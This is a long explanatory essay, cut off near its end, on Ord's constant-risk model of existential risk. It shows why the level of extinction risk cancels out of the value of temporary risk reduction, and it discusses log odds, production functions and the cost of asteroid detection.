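# Does a low, constant risk of extinction still make existential risk work a priority?

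## What is the argument, and whom does it answer?

Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct, or permanently and drastically loses its potential. Since the early 2000s, a number of philosophers have argued that reducing this risk should be a high priority, perhaps the highest, for people's money and labour, because if humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than have lived so far. A common objection is that, even if this is true, extinction is too unlikely to be worth working on. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction this century at one in a thousand may see little reason to rank it above malaria or poverty, which are certain to do harm and are already doing it.

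On the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2020, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a short reply to sceptics who think the risk of extinction is low (transcript in Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*). He argued that if the risk is low and stays low, humanity can expect to last a very long time. A risk of 1% per century gives it about a hundred centuries on average, while a risk of 50% gives it about two. If the sceptics' lower figure is right, extinction is less likely but would also be a much greater loss, and in the simplest model the two effects cancel.

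### The terms

Ord reasons in terms of expected value, the usual tool for weighing uncertain outcomes. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue with a one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand people has an expected value of a hundred lives. Similarly, the owner of a £300,000 house with a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down this year faces an expected loss of £300, and it makes sense to insure the house even though it will almost certainly not burn down. A low probability is therefore never enough by itself to dismiss a danger.

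The price of the house stays at £300,000 whatever the odds of a fire, but the value of the future that extinction would destroy depends on how likely humanity is to go extinct later. The value that extinction this century would remove is the *loss if extinction happens*, and the *expected loss* is that value multiplied by the probability of extinction this century. The objection from low risk rests only on the probability. Ord replies that the same low probability, if it continues in later centuries, makes the loss large.

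The *risk per century*, written r, is the chance that humanity goes extinct in a given century if it has survived until then. Estimates for the present century vary widely. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in six. *High risk, low reward*, an article by the philosopher David Thorstad in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, cites a 2008 Oxford conference whose participants gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction by 2100. According to Wiblin, William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and colleague of Ord's, thought the figure was under 1%. If the value of existential risk work did not depend on r, people could decide whether to do it without settling this disagreement.

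Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential risks as risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He includes a collapse of civilisation from which there is no recovery and a dystopia with no way out. Under a totalitarian world government that nobody could ever overthrow, for example, billions of people might go on living, yet most of what humanity could have achieved would be lost. In *The expected value of the long-term future*, Sittler (2018) objects that the term "existential risk" covers too much, since a catastrophe may shorten the future, make it less populous or make the lives in it worse, and each of these needs its own treatment. Ord avoids this difficulty by simplifying his model to treat every existential catastrophe as extinction, with nothing of value afterwards.

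Derek Parfit, a philosopher whose work shaped the debate, argued in 1984 that extinction would be far worse than other disasters. He compared a war that kills 99% of the world's population with a war that kills everyone. The first would be worse than anything in history, and recovery might take centuries. But Parfit thought the second would be many times worse still, because it would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have come afterwards. Ord's argument needs this premise, because someone who gives no weight to people not yet born will not care whether a low risk implies a long future.

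The last idea is *cause prioritisation*, which means deciding which problems should get limited money and labour by comparing how much good an extra unit would do. People who practise it usually look at scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is how much harm a problem does, so a disease that kills a million people a year has a larger scale than one that kills a thousand. Tractability is how far extra effort would reduce the problem. A disease with a cheap vaccine ready to distribute is more tractable than one nobody understands. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already gets. Wiblin took an example from Ord's book, the Biological Weapons Convention, a global treaty that had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's.

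The objection from low risk is primarily that the problem is small in scale because its probability is small. Someone who raises it can still accept that the field is neglected and that the work would succeed.

### The trivial model

Advocates of existential risk work had an answer to this before Ord's model, and a simpler one. Sittler, following Ord, calls it the *trivial model*:

V = (1 − R)A

Here A is the value of humanity reaching its full potential, R is the total risk of extinction before it gets there, and V is the expected value of the future. Any cut in R raises V by the size of the cut multiplied by A. If A is worth, for illustration, ten million centuries like the present one, then a project that lowers R by one in a million has an expected value of ten such centuries. Hardly anything one could do for people alive today would match that. Thorstad calls this conclusion the *astronomical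 value thesis*, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value. On this reasoning, the sceptic's low probability hardly matters, because A is large enough to outweigh it.

The trivial model is hard to apply because nobody has much idea what A or R is. A is the value of complete success, and the model assigns zero value to anything less. It therefore values humanity dying out after another thousand centuries the same as humanity dying out now, though the later extinction would clearly be better, even if humanity never reached its full potential. One can avoid this problem by supposing that the only possible outcomes are a risk-free utopia and no utopia at all, but then R becomes the entire risk of failing to reach utopia, over a period of unknown length. Valuing a project also requires estimating its effect on R, which Sittler thinks is even harder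 than estimating R itself.

He also warns against using this century's risk in place of R, an easy mistake to make because the risk for one century is the number people have estimates for. Suppose the risk is 1% per century and humanity needs a thousand centuries to reach its potential. The chance of surviving all of them is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000, so R is over 99.99%. Now suppose a project removes this century's risk entirely. Someone who confuses the two numbers will think that the project cuts R from 1% to zero and is worth a hundredth of A. In fact, it raises the chance of reaching A by less than one in two million, because 999 dangerous centuries remain. The mistake overstates the project's value by a factor of about 23,000.

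Ord instead values the future century by century. In the *constant-risk model*, every century that humanity lives through has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk, r. Partial success counts in this model, since a thousand centuries are worth more than ten. People can also at least argue about the estimate the model requires. But the model assumes that r and v never change, and both assumptions are strong.

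### From the 2014 report to *The Precipice*

Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, originally presented the model as a check on enthusiasts, not a reply to sceptics. He wrote in the abstract that several people had argued that reducing existential risk was of overwhelming moral importance, but that on a simple and natural model its value came out as "large, but not overwhelming". He then used the model to find out what one would have to assume for the value to become vast. He did not doubt that the cause mattered, and in the same year Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing existential risk from emerging technologies*, urged policymakers to take account of improbable but very high-impact extinction risks.

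In a manuscript of January 2018, Sittler built on *Modelling Risk Reduction*, a text that Ord had shared with him, and worked out several versions of the model, some with constant risk and some with changing risk. (Later writers cite the manuscript under the name Adamczewski.) The manuscript quotes Ord on the difficulty of showing that existential risk work has overwhelming value. If the risk per century is high, not much future is left to save, and if it is low, nobody can make a large absolute change in the chance of that future happening. Ord adds that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes".

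*The Precipice* brought the argument to a wider public in 2020. Ord kept technical detail out of the main chapters, so the model appears in an appendix on the value of protecting humanity. Wiblin summarised the book's argument in the interview, saying that whether the risk of extinction this century is high or low should not affect the value of working on it.

Thorstad later used the same model, which he calls the Simple Model and credits to Ord, to attack the astronomical value thesis. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his article also credits Adamczewski. The model has thus been used to restrain enthusiasts, to answer sceptics and to argue that high risk weakens the case for existential risk work. These uses don't contradict each other. Ord told his interviewers that on this model the work is important, but not overwhelmingly so, and he saw the modest result as a strength because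 nobody could accuse him of choosing a model that favoured his cause.

### Sceptics and allies

Ord drew two conclusions that most people find surprising. The first concerns a *temporary reduction*, which cuts this century's risk but leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. On the constant-risk model, a temporary reduction by a given fraction has the same value at every level of risk, so cutting the risk from 2% to 1% is worth as much as cutting it from 20% to 10%. The second concerns a *lasting reduction*, which lowers the risk in many or all future centuries. The lower the risk already is, the more valuable it is to halve it for good, which is the opposite of what people expect.

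Ord said that most people who doubt the value of existential risk work seem to do so because they think the risks are small, and that they forget that small risks make survival more valuable. This is a good reply to sceptics who think the risk is low and will stay low. It doesn't answer those who think the risk is low this century but will be high in the next, because they never believed in a long future.

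Many sceptics are probably of the first kind, since one of the best reasons for a low estimate is humanity's track record. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about two thousand centuries, which would have been almost impossible at a risk of 1% per century. Ord infers that the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes is below one in two thousand per century. That inference holds only if the risk has not been rising. A sceptic who extends it to all risks, including those that people create, has already assumed something close to the constant-risk model and cannot easily object when Ord uses that model.

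The reply does not answer another kind of sceptic, who distrusts expected value when probabilities are tiny and stakes are vast. This sceptic worries about what philosophers call *fanaticism*, where a very small chance of an astronomical gain ends up dictating every decision. Telling them that the stakes are even larger than they thought will only strengthen this worry.

Ord's allies also face a problem. They usually argue that people should work on existential risk now because the risk is high. 80,000 Hours, in *The case for reducing existential risks*, points out that within little more than a decade of the first nuclear weapons, a handful of decision-makers had the power to destroy civilisation. Ord's own figure of one in six supports the same kind of argument. But if the risk is one in six in this century and in every later one, humanity can expect to last only about six centuries, so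 saving it from this century's dangers achieves rather little. Ord admitted that there was "something perhaps going wrong there". He responds by dropping the assumption of constant risk and supposing that the danger is high now but may fall.

Ord's interviewers disagreed about the argument. Robert Wiblin found it very satisfying, a neat "gotcha" for people who would rather not work on the problem because it is unlikely. Arden Koehler found it suspicious. She did not claim to have found an error, but she doubted that everyone who worries more about high risks could be making a mistake, and she wondered whether a large risk might also be easier to reduce. Her suspicion is reasonable. In ordinary life, a more probable threat is a better reason to act. If Ord's calculation gives the same result at every level of risk, that must be because he assumes that r and v stay fixed forever, that the work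 helps only in this century, and that the right measure of the work is the fraction of the risk it removes.

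## Why does the level of risk cancel out?

The constant-risk model is simple enough to check by hand. It keeps the value of a century (v) and the risk of extinction (r) the same in every century, and assigns no value to anything after extinction. For now, we also assume that people can change the risk only in their own century. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that economists would start with this kind of model. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calls its assumptions restrictive, and much of the later debate is about which of them to drop.

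### The value of the future

If the risk is 10% per century, humanity has a 90% chance of getting through this century, an 81% chance of getting through this one and the next, and a 72.9% chance of getting through three. In general, the chance of getting through n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ. Each century adds v if humanity gets through it, so the expected value of the future is

V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …]

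The terms in the brackets form a *geometric series*, which means that each one is the previous one multiplied by the same number, here 1 − r. The series never ends, but its terms shrink fast enough to have a finite total. Call that total S. Multiplying S by 1 − r produces the same list of terms with the first one missing, so

S − (1 − r)S = 1 − r

The left-hand side is just rS. Dividing by r gives S = (1 − r)/r, and therefore

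V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four times as much as one century, and at 0.1% it is worth 999 times as much. If r were zero, the terms would never shrink and the total would be infinite, so the formula works only if r is above zero.

Ord takes the average lifespan to be 1/r, which gives a hundred centuries at a risk of 1% and two at 50%. Thorstad's formula gives 99 and one, and Sittler has the same numbers. They differ only because Ord counts the century in which humanity dies out in full, while Thorstad and Sittler count a century only if humanity survives to the end of it. Ord's series therefore starts with an extra 1, for the century already under way, and adds up to 1/r.

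The two ways of counting always differ by one century. That hardly matters when the risk is low, but at 50% it makes one estimate twice the other. Neither is quite right, because extinction could come in any year of the last century, so counting half of that century would be a reasonable compromise. The choice doesn't affect the value of reducing the risk.

### The value of a temporary reduction

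Suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk, lowering it from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century then rises by f·r. For example, halving a 10% risk raises the chance of survival by five percentage points, from 90% to 95%.

Next, one needs to know what surviving the century is worth. On Ord's way of counting, humanity has the present century either way, and survival adds a future worth v/r from the next century onwards. On Thorstad's, that later future is worth only v(1 − r)/r, but survival also secures the present century, which would otherwise count for nothing. Adding v to v(1 − r)/r gives v/r again. (Counting half of the last century leads to the same answer.)

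The value of the project is the extra chance of survival multiplied by the value of survival:

f·r × v/r = f·v

The risk appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out. Thorstad's proof is slightly longer and subtracts the value of the future without the project from its value with the project. Halving this century's risk raises the value of the future from 4v to 4.5v if the risk is 20% per century, and from 49v to 49.5v if it is 2%. The two futures differ greatly in value, but the project adds half a century's value to each.

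The same thing happens at any level of risk. This is what halving it achieves in four cases:

| Risk this century | Risk removed | Future at stake | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 percentage points | 2v | 0.5v |
| 10% | 5 percentage points | 10v | 0.5v |
| 1% | 0.5 percentage points | 100v | 0.5v |
| 0.1% | 0.05 percentage points | 1,000v | 0.5v |

The amount of risk removed shrinks by a factor of 500 from the top row to the bottom row, and the future at stake grows by the same factor.

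The table also shows why Ord found "no sweet spot" between high and low risk. A medium risk leaves a fair amount of risk to remove and a fairly long future to save, but the product of the two is no larger than at high or low risk, because in this model doubling the risk always halves the future at stake. The product would peak at a medium risk if the future at stake shrank slowly at first as the risk rose, and then quickly.

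Sittler makes an easy mistake here. He calculates how much the expected duration of civilisation changes for each unit of risk removed, which is 1/r. At a risk of 1%, this is 100 centuries per unit, and he concludes that halving the risk would add fifty centuries. But a unit of risk is 100 percentage points, and halving a 1% risk removes only half a point. The gain is therefore 0.005 × 100, or half a century. Gaining fifty centuries would require removing fifty percentage points of risk, and the total risk is only one point.

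Sittler reaches the correct figure in his next step, where he measures the work by the fraction of the risk it removes. He attributes the much lower result to diminishing returns, saying that the last few percentage points of risk are probably the hardest to remove. But diminishing returns do not explain the drop from fifty centuries to half a century, because halving a 1% risk has the same value however hard it is to do. They are a reason to measure the work in fractions, and Ord guesses that equal fractions are about equally hard to remove.

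### Loss and expected loss

People who ask whether a low risk makes extinction matter more may have either of two quantities in mind. One is the loss if extinction happens, v/r, which grows as the risk falls. At a risk of 10% per century, humanity would lose an average of ten centuries if it went extinct, and at 0.1% it would lose an average of a thousand.

The other is the expected loss from this century's risk:

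r × v/r = v

The expected loss from extinction is one century at every level of risk, because extinction is a hundred times less likely at 0.1% than at 10% but would destroy a hundred times as much.

The £300,000 house in the earlier example had an expected loss of £300. Suppose it stands in a town where house prices rise in proportion to safety, so that a house ten times less likely to burn down costs £3 million. The owner of the more expensive house would lose ten times as much in a fire, but the expected loss is still £300. A device that halved the chance of a fire for one year would therefore be worth £150 to either owner.

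In the constant-risk model, temporarily reducing the risk is no more valuable when the risk is low than when it is high. An enthusiast could miss this and make the opposite mistake to the sceptic's. They might argue that if the risk is only 0.1% per century, humanity has a thousand centuries ahead of it, so the work must be far more valuable than in a more dangerous world. That argument uses the loss if extinction happens instead of the expected loss. Ord's reply to the sceptic shows only that, on these assumptions, a low risk does not weaken the case.

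### Constant risk has no memory

The algebra proves that r cancels, but a simple game may make the reason easier to see. Suppose a guest lives in someone's house, and at the end of every year the owner rolls a die. If it lands on one, the guest must leave. The guest will stay for six years on average if the die has six sides, and for a hundred years if it has a hundred.

Now the owner offers to skip this year's roll. With the six-sided die, the guest is sure to reach next year and can then expect another six years, for a total of seven. With the hundred-sided die, the total rises from 100 to 101. Skipping a roll is worth one extra year in both cases, because the guest gains a safe year and then faces the same odds as before. If the owner tosses a coin to decide whether to skip the roll, which halves this year's risk, the offer is worth half a year.

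The game works like this because each roll of the dice is independent of earlier rolls. A guest who has already stayed for fifty years has the same chance of leaving this year as one who arrived yesterday, and the same expected time remaining. Human lives are different, since someone of eighty can expect fewer further years than someone of twenty. In the constant-risk model, humanity's chance of extinction each century doesn't depend on how long it has already survived. If that chance is known to be 1%, humanity can expect to last another hundred centuries, and if it survives the next fifty, it can still expect another hundred.

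This assumes that people know the rate. In the forum discussion *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, one commenter suggests treating the rate as constant but unknown. Each century humanity survives is then evidence that the rate is low, so humanity's prospects improve with time even though the risk never changes.

The average can also mislead. At a risk of 1% per century, humanity's expected lifespan is 100 centuries, but its chance of lasting that long is only about 37%, and it is slightly more likely than not to be extinct after 69 centuries. A small number of very long futures raises the average, with about one in twenty lasting more than 300 centuries. Even so, most of the expected value lies fairly close to the present. Sittler's formula places half of the expected duration in the first 69 centuries and 99% of it in the first 458, or about 46,000 years. He concludes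 that unless the risk is extremely low, the long-term future in this model means hundreds of thousands of years, or at most millions, not billions.

Sittler considers two pictures of the risk a real civilisation would face. In one, which he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, inventing new technologies is like drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls are white or grey, for inventions that are good or mixed, but a black ball is an invention that would probably destroy civilisation. If the supply of possible inventions never runs out, humanity keeps drawing, and learning to live with old technologies does not protect it from the next one. This makes a constant risk plausible, and even a very low one adds up. At one in a million per century, the chance of surviving for a billion years is about one in 22,000.

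In the other picture, most of the risk comes from a few causes, such as wars between major powers and pandemics. If humanity survived another thousand centuries, that would be strong evidence that it had brought those causes under control, because otherwise it would probably have died out. A civilisation that has lasted a long time should therefore face less risk than it did at the start. The constant-risk model rules out this decline, so anyone who uses it is in effect assuming something like the bottomless urn.

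### Why the gain stops at one century

The largest possible value of f is 1, which means removing all of this century's risk. The project is then worth v. According to the Global Priorities Institute summary, eliminating this century's risk completely could be worth no more than the century itself. Doing so raises the value of the future from 4v to 5v if the risk is 20%, and from 999v to 1,000v if it is 0.1%. As with the skipped roll, humanity gets one safe century and then faces the same risk as before.

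Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% per century, and a project lowers this century's risk by one in a million. Surviving this century is worth a hundred centuries on average, so the project is worth a ten-thousandth of a century, or a little under four days of human existence. In the trivial model, lowering the total risk by one in a million could be worth ten centuries. The project is worth much less in the constant-risk model because it only helps humanity reach the next century, which is just as dangerous.

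A century of human existence is still a great deal, but whether a project is worth funding also depends on its cost. Sittler reports that Ord thinks adding half a century to civilisation's expected duration may be very valuable, but that the benefit is roughly proportionate to the difficulty of achieving it. Halving this century's risk might require people to give up some new technologies or live with much more security and surveillance.

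The cap depends heavily on the assumption of constant risk. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version of Thorstad's paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one reader objected that this assumption guarantees eventual extinction and so sharply limits how much good existential risk work can do. The reader pointed out that even at a risk of one in ten thousand per century, humanity would have almost no chance of lasting ten billion years. Thorstad replied that extinction has probability 1 in the model, which is not strictly a guarantee, and that a risk that falls too slowly has the same result.

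The reader was right that the model limits the value of the work, but the limit of one century comes from assuming that the risk never falls. Eventual extinction alone would not produce it. Suppose the risk in each century were 10% divided by the number of the century, so 10% in this one, 5% in the next, 3.3% in the one after that, and so on. Humanity would still die out eventually with probability 1. But its chance of reaching distant centuries would shrink so slowly that its expected lifespan, and therefore the value of getting through this century, would be infinite.

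## Is a small risk as easy to halve as a large one?

A temporary reduction is worth f·v whatever the risk, but only because the calculation compares equal fractions. In practice, money and labour can reduce a risk only through things like vaccines and telescopes, and how far these lower it is an empirical question.

### Percentage points and fractions

Suppose a project removes an absolute amount a of this century's risk, lowering it from r to r − a. The chance of survival rises by a, and survival is worth v/r, so the project is worth

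a × v/r = a·v/r

Now r does not cancel. Removing a tenth of a percentage point of risk is worth 0.005v if the risk is 20%, and a hundred times more, 0.5v, if the risk is 0.2%.

*High risk, low reward* considers whether this measure could help pessimists, who think the risk is high. They might object that cutting a risk from 20% to 10% is harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%, and that it would be fairer to compare a cut from 20% to 19% with a cut from 2% to 1%. But this comparison is worse for them, because under Thorstad's formula the cut from 2% to 1% is worth ten times as much.

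The formula applies only if the risk is at least as large as the reduction. At a risk of 0.2%, it gives a value of 5v for removing a whole percentage point, but there is only a fifth of a point to remove, and removing all of it is worth v.

A low risk does not imply that the work is more valuable. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is probably much harder when the risk is 0.2% than when it is 20%, because it means removing half of the risk rather than one two-hundredth of it. This is why Sittler measures the work by the fraction of the risk it removes.

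Comparing the two cases requires knowing how many percentage points the same effort would remove from each. A risk of 20% is a better target than a risk of 0.2% only if a million pounds removes more than a hundred times as many points from it. If the money removes exactly a hundred times as many, the two are equally good targets. If it removes only ten times as many, the low risk is the better target, even though the high risk is easier to reduce in percentage points.

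In some simple cases, a small risk would be as easy to halve as a large one. Suppose a virus can cause extinction only if it escapes from a laboratory and then spreads before anyone can contain it. If these two failures are independent, the risk is the product of their probabilities. Halving the chance of an escape then halves the total risk, however likely containment is to fail.

In other cases, a percentage point would be as hard to remove from a small risk as from a large one. Suppose the whole risk comes from similar laboratories, each of which adds a tenth of a percentage point. Closing one for the century removes a tenth of a point whether there are a hundred laboratories or ten, so the work is about ten times as valuable when there are only ten. If the laboratories differ, however, people will probably close the easiest ones first, and each further tenth of a point will be harder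 to remove than the last.

### Does a high risk mean easy improvements?

In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Arden Koehler suggested to Ord that people who care more about high risks might be treating the size of a risk as a sign of how easy it is to reduce. Ord agreed that size was a reasonable guide to how many percentage points one could remove, since it is probably easier to take half a point off a 50% risk than off a 1% risk. But his argument was about what fraction of the risk one could remove.

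Koehler then made the stronger objection that a high risk might also be easier to halve. If the risk is very high, humanity may be doing something really stupid, and stopping might be easy. Ord guessed that "a given proportional change" was roughly equally easy at any level of risk. He made an exception for extremely high risks such as 99.999%, where several causes might each be enough to bring about the disaster.

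Koehler's alternative is plausible. A country with no fire regulations has more fires than one with good regulations, and it can also halve them more easily. But a risk can also be high because nobody understands it. Earlier in the same interview, Ord said he gives higher estimates to unprecedented dangers partly because no track record shows that they are rare. He put the risk this century from technologies nobody has yet foreseen at one in thirty, far above his estimate for all natural risks together. Koehler herself said that people cannot do much about dangers they have no idea about. Some of the largest risks on Ord's list may therefore be among the hardest to halve.

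How easy it is to halve a low risk depends partly on why it is low. If people have already spent heavily on reducing it, they have probably used up the cheap measures, but these may still be available if the risk is low because the hazard is naturally rare. Sceptics who put the risk of extinction at one in a thousand usually have a naturally rare hazard in mind, so diminishing returns to past work give no strong reason to think that this risk is hard to halve.

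### Log odds

Ord suggested that listeners who wanted a more exact rule should measure changes in *log odds*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a risk of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or one to four. The log odds are the logarithm of the odds. Equal steps in log odds multiply the odds by equal factors, so Ord's proposal implies that halving the odds of extinction is about equally hard whatever the starting risk.

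Halving the odds nearly halves a low risk, because the odds and the risk are then almost equal, but it hardly changes a risk close to certainty. At a risk of 99%, for example, the odds are 99 to one, and halving them to 49.5 to one still leaves a risk of 98%.

For a small step of size d, the calculus is short. With natural logarithms, the log odds are ln(r/(1 − r)), and their rate of change with respect to r is 1/(r(1 − r)). Lowering them by d therefore lowers the risk by about r(1 − r)d. Multiplying by v/r gives the value of the step:

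r(1 − r)d × v/r = (1 − r)d·v

The factor r cancels as before, but the formula still contains 1 − r, the chance of surviving the century without the project. The formula is exact only for very small steps, so the table shows what happens when a project halves the odds.

| Risk this century | Risk after halving the odds | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.50v |
| 1% | 0.50% | 0.50v |
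| 20% | 11.1% | 0.44v |
| 50% | 33.3% | 0.33v |
| 90% | 81.8% | 0.09v |
| 99% | 98.0% | 0.01v |

On this scale, halving the odds is worth more when the risk is lower, but the difference is small unless the risk is very high. It is worth 0.45v at Ord's estimate of one in six, and about a tenth more at the sceptic's one in a thousand. For most of the estimates in this debate, it therefore makes little difference whether one uses fractions or log odds. The choice matters for someone who thinks extinction this century is almost certain, because using log odds in this model would give them little reason to work on preventing it.

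However, using log odds doesn't answer Koehler. The scale makes extreme risks hard to change, but at the low end it still depends on the assumption that halving a 1% risk is about as hard as halving a 0.1% risk.

### A model with money and labour

*The value of x-risk reduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replaces Ord's guess with an explicit link between spending and risk. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) It uses a *production function*, the economist's term for a formula that turns inputs into output. The inputs are capital, K, and labour, L, and the formula gives the risk of extinction in each year as

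r = Φ(−√(K·L))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. As capital and labour increase, the point moves left into the tail of the curve, and the risk falls. The value of the future, measured in years of human existence, is 1/r.

The post gives two examples. In the first, capital and labour are both half a unit, the risk is about 31% a year, and the future is worth 3.24 years. Doubling labour raises this to 4.17 years. In the second, capital is half a unit, labour is twenty units, and the future is worth 1,268 years. Doubling capital raises this to 255,754 years. (Without intermediate rounding, the figures are about 1,278 and 258,000.) An extra half unit of input therefore seems to add less than one year when the risk is high and about a quarter of a million years when it is low.

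Most of that gain comes from a different assumption, that a cut in the risk lasts forever. If the cut lasted only one year, the extra capital would add slightly less than one year to the expected future, and the extra labour in the first example would add about 0.22 of a year. The low risk still has some advantage, because doubling an input removes about 22% of the risk in the first example and 99.5% in the second. The formula therefore makes the low risk much easier to halve than the high one, which is the opposite of Koehler's suggestion.

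This is partly because labour multiplies the effect of capital, and the second example has forty times as much labour. If the extra half unit had gone into labour, which was already plentiful, the future would have been worth only about 1,460 years.

The other reason is the shape of the curve. The tail of a normal distribution is extremely thin, so moving a little further out removes nearly all of what is left. Replacing the normal curve with the logistic curve, a similar S-shape with a thicker tail, changes the second example's figures to about 25 and 89. The logistic curve also differs from the normal one in the middle, but it can be rescaled so that the two always differ by less than one percentage point of risk. The figures are then about 220 and 2,020, so the capital raises the value of the future by a factor of nine, compared with 200 for the normal curve. The post gives no evidence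 for preferring the normal curve, and such evidence would be very hard to find because the two curves differ so little at ordinary levels of risk.

The result also depends on how the inputs combine. The square roots imply *constant returns to scale*, so doubling both inputs doubles √(K·L). Raising K and L to the power of 0.2 instead gives diminishing returns, and the same extra capital raises the value of the future only from about 18 years to 29. The second example shows how much a production function can matter, but is not evidence that low risks are easy to cut.

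### Is a high risk more neglected?

The same post attributes to Ord the claim that a high risk is likely to be neglected, so extra work on it has a large effect. Ord did not argue this when he explained the model in the interview. Wiblin introduced the topic by saying that a high risk leaves more to reduce and "should be more tractable", which concerns how easy the work is, not how few people are doing it. Ord then explained the cancellation without mentioning neglectedness.

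He did discuss neglect later in the interview, but for a different reason. Britain has about 1% of the world's people, so if its government pays to reduce the risk of extinction, its citizens receive only about 1% of the benefit to people alive today. A government that considers only its own citizens might therefore underinvest by a factor of a hundred, and by much more if we also count future generations. This argument applies equally to high and low risks. If anything, a high risk might be less neglected because it attracts more attention.

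Neglect also raises the value of extra work only under certain conditions, as *The value of x-risk reduction* points out. People must be able to supply the scarce input. If progress depends on political support, adding researchers may achieve little. Returns must also diminish, so that the first efforts achieve more than later ones. In a field that needs a large body of research before it can do anything useful, later efforts might achieve more.

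Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden give a reason why the size of a risk might be a poor guide to where extra money does the most good. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, their chapter *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025) imagines policymakers who divide a fixed budget between different disasters to save as many people alive today as possible. Because spending on each disaster has diminishing returns, the policymakers move money between them until the last dollar spent on each saves the same expected number of lives. If two threats would each kill everyone, the last dollar then removes the same absolute amount of risk from both, even if one threat is a thousand times larger. Real governments are unlikely to be this careful, but to the extent that they are, they will already have used the easy opportunities that Koehler expects to find in a large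 risk.

### Asteroids

There is little evidence on how the cost of cutting an extinction risk depends on the size of the risk. Asteroids are probably the best case to study, since astronomers can estimate the risk and governments have paid to deal with it.

Asteroids are only one hazard, however, and Ord's cancellation applies to the total risk. All hazards threaten the same future, so choosing between them should involve comparing the percentage points of risk that work on each would remove. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, a fifth of his total of one in six. Halving it would remove a tenth of the total and be worth 0.1v. Halving a hazard a thousand times smaller would be worth a thousand times less. The cost of asteroid work can still show whether small risks are hard to halve.

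In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, Newberry (2021) estimated that the search for asteroids had cost about $600 million. Astronomers had tracked over 95% of asteroids wider than a kilometre. The estimated chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide would hit the Earth in the next century had fallen from about one in 5,000 to one in 120,000. At first sight, the $600 million reduced a very small risk by 96%.

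Most of that fall came from astronomers learning that the asteroids they had found were not going to hit. The search did not change the asteroids' paths. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) likewise says that a catalogue of dangerous objects does not itself eliminate the hazard. A search makes people safer only if they could do something about an asteroid on a collision course. Newberry uses a placeholder of 5% for the chance that early detection would avert the damage. On that figure, the search cut the original risk by about 5%, not 96%. The chance may be even lower for the largest asteroids, since according to Wiblin and colleagues no known method could deflect one big enough to cause human extinction.

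Newberry assumes that another $1.2 billion could bring the risk from the remaining asteroids close to zero, at a cost of about $75,000 per life saved, compared with $31,600 for the earlier work. But he applies the 5% chance only to the earlier work. Applying it to both raises the cost of the further work to about $1.5 million per life saved, 48 times that of the earlier work.

These figures fit Ord's guess fairly well. The later work costs 48 times as much per unit of risk removed, but only about twice as much for removing a similar fraction of the remaining risk. However, Newberry's $1.2 billion is an extrapolation from past spending, so this isn't really an independent test.

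Forecasts of such costs can also be much too low. In 2003, NASA estimated that a search to eliminate 90% of the risk from asteroids less than a kilometre wide would cost $236 million to $397 million. The search would have to find 90% of the dangerous objects larger than 140 metres. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2025) reports that NEO Surveyor, the space telescope NASA is now building to find objects of this size, has a baseline cost of $1.6 billion, up from an earlier estimate of $1 billion. That is about four times the top of the 2003 range, before adjusting for inflation.

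The size of a risk may be a very poor guide to the cost of reducing it. Newberry thinks a catastrophic comet impact is about as likely as one from the remaining asteroids, around one in 120,000. But he expects comets to be significantly more expensive to track, because they spend most of their time far from the Sun, where they are extremely hard to detect.

A commenter on the forum version of Thorstad's paper pointed out that engineers routinely reduce the chance of failure by factors of more than two thousand, for example in aeroplanes and computers, and suggested that civilisation should be harder to break than an aeroplane. But engineers can study crashes and test parts until they fail. Ord notes that nobody can learn from past cases of human extinction in this way.

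*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) treats the effectiveness of measures against global catastrophes as uncertain and proposes a way to calculate how much research into it would be worth. Until such research exists, a reasonable default is to assume that low and high risks are equally hard to halve, because there are plausible reasons for a low risk to be either easier or harder. But if halving a 0.1% risk turned out to cost ten times as much as halving a 10% risk, work on the lower risk would do a tenth as much good per pound.

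## When does a lower risk make the work more valuable?

In the constant-risk model, halving this century's risk adds half a century's worth of value, whatever the level of risk. This holds only if the project protects humanity for a single century and later centuries are worth no more than this one. If either assumption is false, the same fractional cut can be worth far more when the risk is low. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely would then have more reason to support the work than someone who thinks it is likely.

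### Cutting the risk in every century

Suppose a project removes a fraction f of the risk in this century and in every later one. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r for good, and humanity's average lifespan rises from 1/r centuries to 1/[(1 − f)r]. The project is worth the difference:

v/[(1 − f)r] − v/r = [f/(1 − f)]·v/r

Thorstad's way of counting takes one century off both lifespans, so it gives the same answer.

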